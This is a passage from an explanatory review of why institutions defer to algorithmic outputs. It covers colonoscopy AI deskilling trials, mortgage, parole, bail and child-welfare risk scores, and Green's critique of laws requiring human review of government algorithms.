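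A Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform colonoscopies after they stop using AI software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software, and measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

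| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse after losing the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations. But their trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. The inexperienced doctors had gained about a year and a half of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm.

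There is still little direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for such evidence and found only the Polish study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes longer-term colonoscopy data as reassuring.

In the historical cases, the output usually gained its authority before anyone lost a skill. Spanish officers who joined after 2007 learned the job with VioGén already in place. On Flight 447, the two junior pilots had flown mostly highly automated aircraft, and Elish cites the suggestion that this was a main reason they could not recover from the stall. In other cases there was little skill to lose. Freddie Mac's underwriters had seen too few defaults to learn from them, Pennsylvania's parole board could not predict reoffending even before it had guidelines, and the DOGE officials had never judged a humanities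 project.

No case clearly shows that an output gained authority because people had lost skill. Deskilling better explains why an output is hard to remove. The prospect of deskilling can even work against adoption. Judges in one American court ignored risk scores because they saw the scores as a way to supervise and deskill them.

### Accuracy, workload, targets and orders

The evidence that institutions adopted algorithmic tools for their accuracy is strongest in mortgage lending, where Freddie Mac's worksheet identified bad loans that underwriters had missed. It is weakest in parole, where boards ignored prediction tables for decades and then adopted later ones that predicted no better. Accuracy seems to matter most when the institution choosing the tool bears the losses from its errors, as Freddie Mac did and a parole board does not.

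Officials with heavy workloads favour the quickest decision. For a Spanish officer with more than 100 cases, that means accepting the score. A Kentucky judge with a few minutes per hearing could decide just as fast from habit, which often meant setting bail. Lack of time therefore gives an output more authority only if accepting it is easier than doing what the official would have done without it.

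A staff target can penalize employees for overriding an algorithm even when they were right to do so, whereas a liability rule penalizes them only if the override turns out badly and someone notices. The measures at UPS and naviHealth could both penalize correct overrides. If targets were the main cause of deference at naviHealth, reviewers should have departed from the forecast more often whenever managers relaxed the targets.

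Political orders explain several cases without liability, standardization or deskilling. Massachusetts legislators made the life table binding, and Congress tied time credits to a risk category. Both laws left the people applying the output little room to refuse. Kentucky's legislature also gave an order, but judges could easily avoid following it. At the humanities agency, the order to cut grants came before ChatGPT's answers, which mainly supplied reasons for carrying it out.

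### Keeping a person in the decision

Lawmakers usually respond to these problems by requiring a human to review the output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that do so. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines. Others require that officials keep their discretion, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

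Green argues that people cannot reliably provide any of these protections. London police treated facial recognition matches as correct about three times as often as they were. Training does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept an output despite available evidence against it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. American judges override scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Green also objects that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and shifts responsibility from the agency's leaders to frontline staff. This is close to Elish's crumple zone, except that a law creates it.

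In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed a risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But as Green points out, a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so one that never changes a sentence has no purpose.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers the best reply. It studies a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. From August 2016 the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and in the highest-risk cases they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A software fault then miscalculated some of the scores, and workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

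Most of the errors were small, and the study compared different families after the fact, so it does not show that workers would catch every serious mistake. But they could catch some because they had the caller's account and the family's records, neither of which depended on the faulty calculation, whereas the Royal Majesty's paper chart only repeated the GPS positions.

Newer research on judges supports parts of both positions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized field trial of a pretrial risk score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made no fewer errors about who would reoffend than judges who did not see it. This suggests that judges did not follow the score blindly, and that combining it with their own judgment brought little benefit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review a study of 62 judges, some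 of whom outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make better use of facts outside the score, such as aggravating circumstances, while weaker judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

The type of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies finding excessive trust involve diagnosis, where the right answer already exists, as it does for a ship's position. Studies finding algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's outputs after seeing it make mistakes, mostly involve forecasts of what people will do. American judges fit this pattern, but Spanish police may not, since they accept nearly all of VioGén's forecasts. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) adds that experiments on aversion have largely neglected the organization around the decision-maker, which could account for such exceptions.

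Much of the research Green relies on also took place in laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes studies of oversight for being mostly either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Testing only the reviewers can also miss the most important choice an institution makes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. If a bank's software automatically refuses applicants with low scores, for example, even excellent loan officers can't correct those decisions because they never see them.

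Green would replace the general requirement for a human reviewer with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that staff can oversee it as proposed, and obtain public approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, and it would probably have stopped anyone from using an undefined one-line prompt to sort humanities grants. It would work less well for outputs that gained their authority after adoption. In July 1995, for example, Freddie Mac could have truthfully told a public hearing that credit scores were there to supplement an underwriter's judgment.
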